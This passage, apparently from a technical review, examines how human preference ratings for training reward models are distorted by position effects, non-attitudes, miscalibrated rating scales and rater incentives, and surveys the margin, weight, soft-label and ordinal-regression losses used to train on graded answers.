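Here p is the probability that the rater prefers the second response, d is its score minus the score of the first, and b is the advantage of coming second. If b is 0.13, the rater prefers the second of two evenly matched responses about 53% of the time, close to the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference. The same b raises a probability of 0.88 only to 0.89. Position therefore matters mostly for close pairs, where it can create a slight preference.

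Randomizing the order of the two responses for each rater makes order effects cancel out in the average, although they still affect individual answers. If one model's responses always come second, the labels will be biased for or against that model.

AI judges can also be sensitive to order. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 judged 291 pairs on which participants had strong preferences, and picked the same response in both orders for only 77.7% of them. Some of the changes may be random variation between runs.

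### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people can answer inconsistently because they have no opinion, not only because they make errors. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some policy questions correlated poorly when he asked again later. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

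A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever considerations come to mind. It may be sincere, but a different wording or order can bring other considerations to mind and change the answer. In a classic example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. People may also choose one option and then rate the other higher, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did in 12% of cases.

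Wu tested how firmly raters hold to their choice between two responses. In each of four trials, fifty people picked a response, then saw the other one labeled as their choice and had to explain why it was better. They did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

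This result shows that a fluent written justification is weak evidence of a considered choice. Wu also treats it as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer, but the participants could no longer compare the responses, and some may have trusted what the page showed more than their own memory. Some justifications drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Participants also never chose again between the same two responses, so the experiment doesn't measure test-retest consistency.

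### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use ratings on a scale of about 0 to 100 rather than comparisons, and a person's ratings can change a great deal without changing which response they prefer. For example, a rater might give two responses 87 and 60 one day, and 54 and 30 another day.

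The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that one person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, and they considered a shift that large to be more than ordinary noise. But if shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation however careful the raters are.

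By this criterion, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate across raters was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The two PRISM rates appear to come from different sets of pairs, which would explain why they differ so much. An appendix reports that 54.9% of a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the median of 56.4% could come from that pool. This larger pool seems to match pairs by prompt alone, so it would include different responses to the same prompt. Its inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If the rate measured unstable opinions about the same content, it should fall as the content becomes more alike.

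Even in the smaller set, many of the ratings counted as inconsistent were for different responses, which a rater can reasonably score differently. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because its 240 "inconsistencies" include about 106 cases in which raters correctly distinguished between two prompts. The 673 observations cover seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other, for example because it concerned younger children. These four pairs account for 392 observations, and in 27% of those observations raters gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, according to the definitions in the appendix.

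### The 44 repeated items

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The two ratings in each case differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers classified the cases by, among other things, the type of content, whether the response was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

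| Category | Cases | Example, with one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 |

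In the first example, no sensible preference could explain why the same greeting scored 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. Inconsistent ratings of the neutral answer about Kanye are easier to explain, because a rater could see it as balanced one day and evasive the next.

These cases don't show how common inconsistent ratings are, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points and don't report how many identical items received similar ratings. Finding 44 inconsistent repeats would be far more worrying out of 60 than out of 1,000.

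The sample also gives little support to the paper's main concern about value-laden judgements. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 with factual content. Only 4 of the 44 cases were value-laden, and none of those was a non-attitude. Greetings may dominate because people repeat them word for word more often than other messages.

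The researchers used content to assign the categories, so much of the strong link between content and category comes from their method. They still take the link as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical ratings.

### Effects of wording on harm ratings

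Three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms made the same request in different words. Ratings for these pairs differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of 281 observations, but by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

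PluriHarms attributes such gaps to wording. However, nobody in the study rated exactly the same prompt twice, so some of the gaps might have appeared even with identical wording. A single researcher also decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably disagree with those decisions. For example, a plan to "maximize" a reactor's output could sound more like ordinary engineering than a request to ignore alarms.

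Averaging over many raters helps to separate the effect of wording from random variation. The two versions of the reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have moved people in the same direction. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, individual ratings differed by more than 30 points in 22.2% of cases, but these differences mostly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

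### Harm majorities after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent raters consider prompts more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. For this analysis, they used a new measure:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme ÷ variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and included a rater's scores for a theme only if there were at least five. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. They then compared raters below the median ratio with those above it.

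This ratio doesn't measure whether people change their answers. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm 90 gets a ratio of 0, while one who scores a request for safety advice differently from a request for dangerous instructions gets a higher ratio. In the prompt-pair analysis, the researchers expected raters to make that kind of distinction. The 13-point gap may therefore mean that people who treat whole themes as dangerous give higher scores than people who judge prompts one by one.

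The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and recording whether the majority scored it above 50. In the main text, they report that removing raters with high ratios flips this result for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they instead report 17 flipped prompts when only low-ratio raters vote and 11 when only high-ratio raters vote, both compared with the full group.

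The paper doesn't reconcile these figures. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, and the combined total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If there were about 150 prompts, removing the high-ratio raters flipped only about 11% of them. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, since close votes are sensitive to who takes part. Without a comparison to random removal, even the lower figure overstates how many flips inconsistency caused.

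### Objections and replies

Inattention alone could produce many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that inconsistencies depend on wording and content. The second point is weaker, because a rater who skims would also react to alarming words, and the link with content comes partly from the classification. They also found that age, income, politics and other traits hardly predict a rater's inconsistency ratio, and that the ratio varies more between themes than between people. This is evidence against blaming a few careless raters, though the ratio itself has problems.

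Projects collect many judgements, so averaging them may cancel out individual errors. The researchers answer that some errors are systematic, and the reactor prompts are a plausible example. Position effects are another if the responses aren't shown in random order.

Even random errors make it harder to measure degrees of preference. Wu swapped randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's comparisons and trained two small reward models on the altered data. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average reward difference halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one.

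The Bradley-Terry model predicts this kind of shrinkage. A reward difference of 2 in A's favor means A wins 88% of the time. If 16% of labels are then swapped at random, A still wins most comparisons, but its share falls to 0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16, or 0.76, which corresponds to a reward difference of only about 1.1.

Developers could extend the noise model with parameters for unreliable raters and ambiguous items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But they object that a single noise model would treat different problems alike. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the question when raters construct their preferences, and fix the task when raters misunderstand it.

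A rater who has no opinion and answers at random picks each response half the time, as does one who has thought carefully and finds the responses equally good. A reward difference of zero describes both raters, so the difference between them sometimes doesn't matter for training. It does matter when raters without an opinion follow a cue such as length or position, because a reward model can then learn the cue as if people valued it. It also matters when deciding what to do next, since asking more people won't fix an unclear question.

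Repeated items take time that raters could spend on new ones. The researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this is enough only to find raters who answer almost at random. A measured consistency of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points with 20 repeats and about 9 with 100.

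Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They didn't train one to find out.

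## Calibration: whether the same answer means the same thing

Ratings are calibrated when the probability a developer assigns to each degree of preference matches how often people prefer the chosen response. If the developer converts "better" into a soft label of 0.80, for example, people should prefer the chosen response about 80% of the time across all comparisons rated "better". Ratings can be miscalibrated even when raters are consistent and agree about every winner. Some raters draw the line between "better" and "much better" earlier than others, and the number assigned to "better" may be wrong for everybody.

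### Raters with different thresholds

Suppose two raters both perceive a difference of 1.2 between two responses, in the units of the Bradley-Terry model. The strict rater moves from "slightly better" to "better" at 1 and to "much better" at 2, and so answers "better". The generous rater has thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and so answers "much better". If the developer converts these answers to 0.80 and 0.95, the target reward differences are the log odds:

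strict rater: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

generous rater: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

A difference of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.77, so both targets are too high, and the generous rater's error is more than twice the strict rater's.

If pairs are assigned to the two raters at random, the average soft label for such pairs is 0.875 on every topic and the target is 1.95, so the reward model exaggerates these differences to the same extent everywhere. If instead the strict rater judges all the medical questions and the generous rater judges all the poems, the reward model learns a difference of 1.39 for medicine and 2.94 for poetry, although the responses were equally far apart. With the same penalty for drift, the language model has about twice as much to gain from improving its poems as from improving its medical answers. Hiring more poetry raters doesn't help if they all learn the same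 generous habit from one vendor. HelpSteer3-Preference carries this risk, because one vendor supplied the multilingual comparisons and another the rest.

Raters do differ this much in how they use a scale. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters varied less when they compared two items, but some never called a tie and one did so 25.7% of the time. Raters who called more ties also agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality, but the same pattern would appear if those raters found the differences hard to see.

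### Standardizing scores and fitting personal thresholds

The simplest remedy is the one Whitfill and Slocum used on their raters' stated payments, which is to divide each rater's answers by their standard deviation. (For ordinary ratings, researchers usually subtract the rater's average too. For preferences, zero already means "no difference", so subtracting the average could turn real preferences into ties.) Suppose the true differences are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and the project codes the answers as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign for the other response. The strict rater's answers have a standard deviation of 2.16 and the generous rater's 2.61. For the pair with a difference of 1.2, the standardized answers are

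strict rater: 2 / 2.16 = 0.93

generous rater: 3 / 2.61 = 1.15

The generous rater's score was 50% higher than the other rater's before standardizing and 24% higher afterwards. Some of the gap remains because dividing by a constant only stretches or shrinks the whole scale, while the two raters differ in where they place the boundaries between ratings.

Standardizing also assumes that every rater saw a similar mix of comparisons. If the poems really did differ more in quality than the medical answers, standardizing would erase that difference from the ratings. Random assignment within each topic would make the assumption reasonable, but it would also prevent most of the bias between topics, so there would be less need to standardize.

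Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, avoids the problem when it ranks each rater's comparisons separately. But it can't rank two comparisons that got the same answer, and MultiPref's raters could choose only two strengths, slight and clear, and chose one much more often than the other. Kaufmann and colleagues give this as one likely reason why stated strength helped their reward model so little.

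A more complete remedy estimates each rater's thresholds. The usual model is

probability that rater j gives answer k or a lower one = F(c_jk − d)

Here d is the reward difference, c_jk is the threshold at which rater j moves above answer k, and F is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. When d is 1.2, the strict rater says "much better" 31% of the time and the generous rater 55% of the time. We can therefore learn little about a rater's thresholds from one answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a single set of thresholds for all raters together with the reward model, which the next section describes. If each rater has their own thresholds, a scale of six answers has five thresholds per rater.

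Few raters give enough answers to estimate that many thresholds. Even if the reward differences were known exactly, 100 comparisons close to a threshold would locate it only to within about 0.4 either way, and the two raters' first thresholds are just 0.5 apart. MultiPref's 227 raters gave about 184 answers each on average, spread over the whole scale. HelpSteer3-Preference had about 20 to 30 answers per rater. A project can pull each rater's thresholds towards the group average, more strongly for raters with fewer answers, but then it barely corrects for occasional raters.

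The model also can't be used to tell a rater who uses strong words freely from one who feels every difference twice as strongly, because both give the same answers if their errors scale in the same way. Attributing the pattern to vocabulary is therefore a convention, much like the ones Robbins described for comparing satisfaction between people. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* notes a similar ambiguity between prompts, since thresholds can account for any change in how noisy the answers are if they can vary freely between prompts.

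### Anchor comparisons

A project can measure thresholds more directly by giving every rater the same set of comparisons, called anchors, mixed in with their ordinary work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose perhaps 30 comparisons that range from near-ties to clear wins, from every topic the raters cover.
2. Have a large group vote on each one, to establish what share of people prefer each response.
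3. Give the anchors to every rater without marking them as special.
4. For each rater, convert an answer into the average share for the anchors on which that rater gave it.

Suppose the anchors have true differences spread evenly from 0 to 3. The strict rater says "better" about those between 1 and 2, where the average share is 0.81. The generous rater says "much better" about those between 1 and 3, where the average share is 0.87. The targets for the original pair become 1.47 and 1.88, instead of 1.39 and 2.94. The remaining gap comes from the generous rater using one answer for everything above 1, so no conversion of that answer can distinguish larger differences from smaller ones in that range.

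Many projects include items with an obvious answer to catch raters who aren't paying attention. These make poor anchors, since both strict and generous raters will call an obvious winner "much better". Anchors work only if raters apply the same thresholds to them as to everything else and mostly favour the same response as the group. A rater who prefers the other response on ten of the 30 anchors has different tastes, and those ten answers don't show how that rater uses the word "much". Anchors require a moderate amount of extra rating. With 100 voters per anchor, establishing the shares takes 3,000 votes, and every new rater's first 30 answers go to calibration.

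### Confusion-matrix models

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a way to correct for raters' habits without knowing the correct answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data. The method assumes that each comparison has an unobserved true preference (A, a tie or B) and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true preference. A rater who avoids committing has high numbers in the column for ties.

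The algorithm starts from provisional estimates and alternates between two calculations. It works out how probable each true preference is, given the raters' answers and their tables:

probability of true preference t ∝ (overall frequency of t) × (each rater's probability of giving their answer when t is true, multiplied together)

It then recalculates the tables and the overall frequencies from those probabilities, and repeats both calculations until the numbers barely change. For example, ignoring ties, suppose the tables show that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B are equally common overall, A gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is truly better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, although most of the raters chose B.

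Huang and colleagues discard the comparisons that the algorithm classifies as ties and weight the rest by how much the reliable raters agree. They then train language models with three methods, including direct preference optimization. They object that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote, but their own weights only partly separate the two. When raters are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-to-2 comparison gets 0.51, because the formula never gives a weight below 0.5.

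They tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by training two open models from 2024 and measuring how often their responses beat those of older GPT-4 models. Of 36 results, 32 improved, 15 of them significantly, and four fell by about one percentage point or less. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, Llama 3's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6% on a benchmark of hard prompts, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on a general benchmark that corrects for response length. The largest gains came with a training method that had failed badly on HelpSteer2, where one win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%.

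Some of this may come from dropping contested comparisons. Simple voting classified 12% of comparisons as ties on both datasets, while Huang and colleagues' method classified 29% as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. To check this, they removed the comparisons on which MultiPref's raters had stated the least confidence. That raised the two win rates only to 45.2% and 36.1%, so their method does more than filter on stated confidence. This check doesn't show how well they would have done by removing the pairs on which the raters split.

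The method can only partly correct for uneven thresholds because it first reduces every answer to A, tie or B. It can detect that a rater calls ties too readily, but it treats "better" and "much better" as the same answer. Keeping all seven options would require estimating 42 numbers per rater instead of 6, from fewer than 200 answers each. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mainly to raters who had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate even with three options.

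HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first answer listed for each comparison as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on up to six. They argue that the differences between these six composite raters are systematic enough to be useful. But only comparisons judged by more people have a fourth or fifth answer, so the differences may come from the comparisons rather than the raters.

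The assumption of a true preference matters more. Huang and colleagues describe it as a statistical device for combining diverse answers, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. But somebody who reliably prefers short responses in a group that likes long ones will still get a low reliability score, and the algorithm will discount their votes. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in these two datasets come from taste or interpretation. The scores also don't fully account for difficulty, although the paper claims they do. Each rater has one error rate for all comparisons that A truly wins, so a rater who happens to be given the close ones will look careless.

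### Calibration curves and the Brier score

All these remedies make raters comparable with one another, but they don't show that the numbers are right. To check that, a project has to compare its raters' answers with the choices of people who had no part in them. For example, it can take every pair in which a rater called one response "much better", show those pairs to new raters, and count how often they prefer the same response. A calibration curve plots this observed share against the probability that the developer assigned to the answer. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal.

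The Brier score summarizes the errors in one number:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

Here f is the assigned probability, and y is 1 if the new rater prefers the same response and 0 otherwise. For all comparisons with the same answer, it splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = (f − q)² + q × (1 − q)

where q is the observed share. The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on how divided people are over the pairs that got this answer. The shares in this table are invented to show the calculation:

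| Answer | Assigned probability | Observed share | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.243 |
| Better | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.220 |
| Much better | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0100 | 0.138 |

"Much better" has the best Brier score here because people are less divided over those pairs, even though its calibration error is as large as that of "better". Calibration isn't enough by itself either. A developer who ignored the answers and gave every pair a soft label of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, provided the responses appeared in random order, but would have learned nothing and would have a Brier score of 0.25.

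Overstating a preference by the same amount can do more damage in training at the top of the scale. Assigning a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.70 raises the target reward difference from 0.85 to 1.39. Assigning 0.95 instead of 0.85 raises it from 1.73 to 2.94, more than twice as much. A project with a limited budget should therefore check the calibration of "much better" first.

An error that inflates every reward difference by the same factor is much easier to repair. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which ignores such errors because it correlates the sizes of the predicted differences with the sizes of the true ones. A reward model that doubled every difference would score a perfect 1, although it would turn a probability of 0.77 into 0.92. A developer could undo the doubling by doubling β, the constant that sets the penalty for drift, but no single constant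 can undo an error that is larger for poems than for medicine. The measure requires the true differences, so researchers can calculate it exactly only in simulations.

### The number of raters a test needs

A calibration curve needs many comparisons but few raters for each. If one new rater judges each of 400 pairs called "much better", and 85% of the new judgments agree with the original ones, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Estimating the share of raters who would agree on one particular pair takes far more raters per pair. When the true share is 75%, five raters give a margin of almost 40 points. A margin of 10 points takes about 72 raters, and a margin of 5 points takes nearly 290.

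A second new rater for each pair is worth paying for, because it shows whether raters give the same answer to very different pairs. Suppose 75% of new raters agree with "slightly better". If the share is 0.75 for every pair, two new raters will choose the same response 62.5% of the time. If new raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, two of them will choose the same response 75% of the time. A soft label of 0.75 would be right on average in both cases, but in the second case it would be wrong for every pair.

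Having two new raters judge 400 pairs at each of three strengths takes 2,400 judgements, which would cost $1,200 at the $0.50 per judgement that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example. The new raters have to come from the population the labels are meant to represent, and the pairs have to include those on which the original raters disagreed. Testing each rater's own calibration would take hundreds of pairs per rater for each answer, which is another reason to use anchors.

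### Evidence on stated confidence

No published test seems to compare each stated degree of preference on a graded scale with the share of new raters who prefer the same response. Such a test may exist under another name, but the studies that use graded answers don't cite one.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* comes closest to measuring calibration, by testing whether a held-out rater agrees with the others. The paper states, however, that this test establishes neither calibration nor equal steps between the answers. Treating the results as a calibration curve would give even weak preferences a soft label of about 0.96, but the selection of comparisons, discussed earlier, inflates that figure. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that people repeat strong preferences more often, but it doesn't measure whether others share them.

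The confidence levels that Stiennon and colleagues worked out for each rater in 2020 are more useful. Each level gives one point on the rater's calibration curve, where the rater agrees 80% of the time with the researchers, who stand in for the population.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) summarizes psychological research as showing that people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates, but that how poorly depends on the question. People show little general overconfidence when they choose between two options and say how sure they are, but they are markedly overconfident when they have to give a range that should contain an unknown number. A pairwise comparison resembles the two-option task, which is mildly encouraging. But the two-option questions in that research have correct answers, and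 a rater who is rightly sure of their own preference can still be wrong about how many people share it.

Psychologists have long found that people attach quite different probabilities to words such as "likely". "Much better" is even harder to read as a probability because it can describe either the size of a difference or the rater's confidence in it, so we can't use overconfidence research to predict how far off such an answer will be.

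Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numerical estimates in their own study for these reasons. They asked 480 people to look at images of handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each image. The researchers turned each person's answers into probabilities and averaged them into a soft label for the image. They counted "unsure" as much as "yes" in one version of the label and half as much in the other. Somebody who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributed a probability of 0.50 for each digit in the first version, and 0.67 for 7 and 0.33 for 1 in the second.

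They then trained small image classifiers on either these soft labels or the majority answer alone, and measured how far the classifiers' probabilities were from people's answers using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. In the most capable of the three classifiers, soft labels reduced the divergence on images where people disagreed from 1.66 to 0.67 for ordinary digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for ambiguous ones. On images where everyone agreed, soft labels made almost no difference. Because both sets of labels came from the same new judgements, the improvement can't be due to correcting old mistakes in the data.

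The two ways of counting "unsure" gave nearly identical results, 0.67 and 0.66 for the ordinary digits. With six people per image, most of the information about uncertainty came from the spread of their answers, and the number assigned to a word hardly mattered. With one rater per comparison, as in many preference datasets, there is no spread, so the soft label depends entirely on that number.

The study measures the calibration of classifiers and does not establish whether people who say "unsure" are wrong more often. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their averages ignore that some people say "unsure" more readily than others, and they warn against extending the results to language.

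### Defining "slightly better" as 75% of people

In their paper on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues propose telling raters in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The developer could then use 0.75 as the soft label without guessing.

The instruction would give strict and generous raters the same threshold. It would also stop raters from mixing up the size of a difference, their own confidence and the share of people who agree.

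This instruction would also make the scale measure what share of people prefer a response, which suits a Bradley-Terry reward model but not a developer who wants to know how strong the preferences are. Raters with minority tastes would have to answer against their own preference. For example, somebody who prefers B but expects 75% of people to prefer A should say that A is slightly better. If everyone followed the instruction well, raters would agree almost unanimously even on a pair that divides the population.

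The steps are also coarse. On the five-point scale that Liu and colleagues discuss, the answers mean 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A rater who correctly believes that 85% of people prefer A has no matching answer. Rounding to the nearest one always gives 0.75, and a target of 1.10 instead of 1.73. To be right on average, raters would have to say "slightly better" 60% of the time and "better" 40% of the time, and nobody would do that deliberately. Differences between raters' estimates would produce roughly this kind of mix, but not necessarily in the right proportions. Adding answers at 0.6 and 0.9 would reduce the problem.

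It is less certain that raters can estimate the share of people who prefer A at all. The comparison with Galton's ox is weak here, because the people who guessed its weight could see the animal and had no personal reason to guess high or low. Raters estimating what other people prefer start from their own preference, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect). Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and everybody overestimates the support for their own choice by 10 points. Those who prefer A say 80%, those who prefer B say 60% for A, and the average is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.74. Most of the bias cancels out, but the remaining 4 points exaggerate the majority. With a single rater per pair, none of the bias cancels within the pair.

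If raters are drawn at random from the population and honestly choose the response they prefer, the hard labels match the population's preference on average, and raters don't need to know anything about other people. The 75% instruction gets more information from each answer but relies on raters knowing what others prefer. A pilot could show whether this trade-off is worthwhile by asking raters to estimate the shares for 50 pairs on which a few hundred people have already voted, and drawing the calibration curve.

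### Checking and paying raters

Raters who hurry can spoil the calibration of any scale, and a developer who sees only the finished labels can't easily tell who hurried. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse how many checks a developer needs to find out, and how to pay raters based on the results. They cover only plain choices and leave graded answers to future work.

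In their model, a rater judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. One way to estimate η is to have an expert repeat some of the comparisons and see how often the two agree:

agreement with an expert = (1 + c × η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the rater and the expert lean the same way on a typical pair. If careful raters choose A with probability 0.7 and the expert does so with probability 0.9, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.32. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 66% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 63% of the time. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% risk of error each way would take about 2,400 checks. The paper's own calculations, which assume the best possible test, give between 100 and 500 checks on three real datasets where most pairs are close. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would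 have to do so much checking that the company could just as well hire the expert to rate the pairs.

The alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice:

agreement with oneself = (1 + η × (1 − δ)) / 2

where δ is the chance that a careful rater's second answer is no better than a random guess. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time and the one who sometimes flips a coin 86% of the time, and about 110 repeats would separate them. *How Humans Help LLMs* therefore recommends self-consistency checks, which cost less and don't penalize unusual tastes.

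The recommendation depends heavily on δ being small. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same response as before 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ was 0.64, and telling the two raters apart would take about 1,900 repeats, almost as many as with the expert. The study's participants judged answers to their own questions and could switch to a tie, so δ may be smaller on other tasks, but a company should measure it before relying on the recommendation.

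The coin-flip model also leaves out fixed habits, such as always picking the longer response. Once raters' pay depends on consistency, following such a habit becomes the easiest way to earn that pay.

The paper compares two kinds of bonus. A binary contract pays a fixed sum if the rater's measured agreement passes a threshold, and a linear contract pays in proportion to it. Both fall short of the ideal in which the company can observe care directly, and the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks n grows:

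- binary contract: in proportion to 1 / √(n × ln n)
- linear contract: in proportion to 1 / n

Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay, but only to a little under half with a binary bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other contract makes the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does as checks are added. Earlier researchers favoured the binary bonus, but they assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, whereas a rater can be careful on any share of the pairs.

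For graded answers, a company could pay according to the Brier score. Suppose each answer stands for a probability f that another rater would prefer the same response. A new rater later judges the pair, and y is 1 if they prefer that response and 0 if they don't. The first rater earns 10 cents × (1 − (f − y)²). The average of (f − y)² is smallest when f equals the true share of raters who prefer that response, so raters earn most by reporting what they expect. The incentive is weak, because a rater who believes the share is 0.75 but reports 0.95 loses only 0.4 cents per comparison on average. The payment would therefore discourage regular exaggeration more than occasional carelessness. It fits the 75% instruction well, since both concern other people's choices. It would not work if the scale is supposed to record how large a difference is, because no later vote can show whether the rater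 reported that correctly.

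## Turning graded answers into training targets

Most developers discard how strongly raters preferred one response when they train the reward model, according to Lambert. He adds that some projects have used this information to improve their models, but that doing so has not become standard.

Developers who train on the strength of a preference have mostly modified the Bradley-Terry loss. They subtract a margin from the reward difference, multiply the loss by a weight, or replace hard labels with soft ones. Ordinal regression estimates from the data how large a reward difference each answer represents.

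### Four losses

In the formulas below, d is the score of the response the rater preferred minus the score of the other, and F is again the logistic function. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −ln F(d).

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers subtracted a margin m from the reward difference:

loss = −ln F(d − m)

They set m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure", and also tried margins a third as large. A pair with a margin of 3 needs a reward difference d of 4 to have the same loss as a pair with no margin and a difference of 1. If raters perceive d plus a logistic error, F(d − m) is the probability that they perceive a difference larger than m.

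For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues put the number outside the logarithm, as a weight w:

loss = −w × ln F(d)

The weight is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Giving a pair a weight of 3 is much like training the reward model on it three times. Unlike a margin, a weight doesn't require the reward difference to reach any particular size.

Apple's developers used fixed soft labels for the models that Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describe. The loss is the usual one for a soft label z, written in terms of d:

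loss = −z × ln F(d) − (1 − z) × ln F(−d)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for the four answers, from strongest to weakest. They correspond to target reward differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

In the same paper, published in March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues propose ordinal regression. Each answer covers a range of perceived differences between a lower and an upper threshold, and the loss is

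loss = −ln [F(c_upper − d) − F(c_lower − d)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that a rater gives this answer when the reward difference is d. Training adjusts one shared set of thresholds together with the reward model, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

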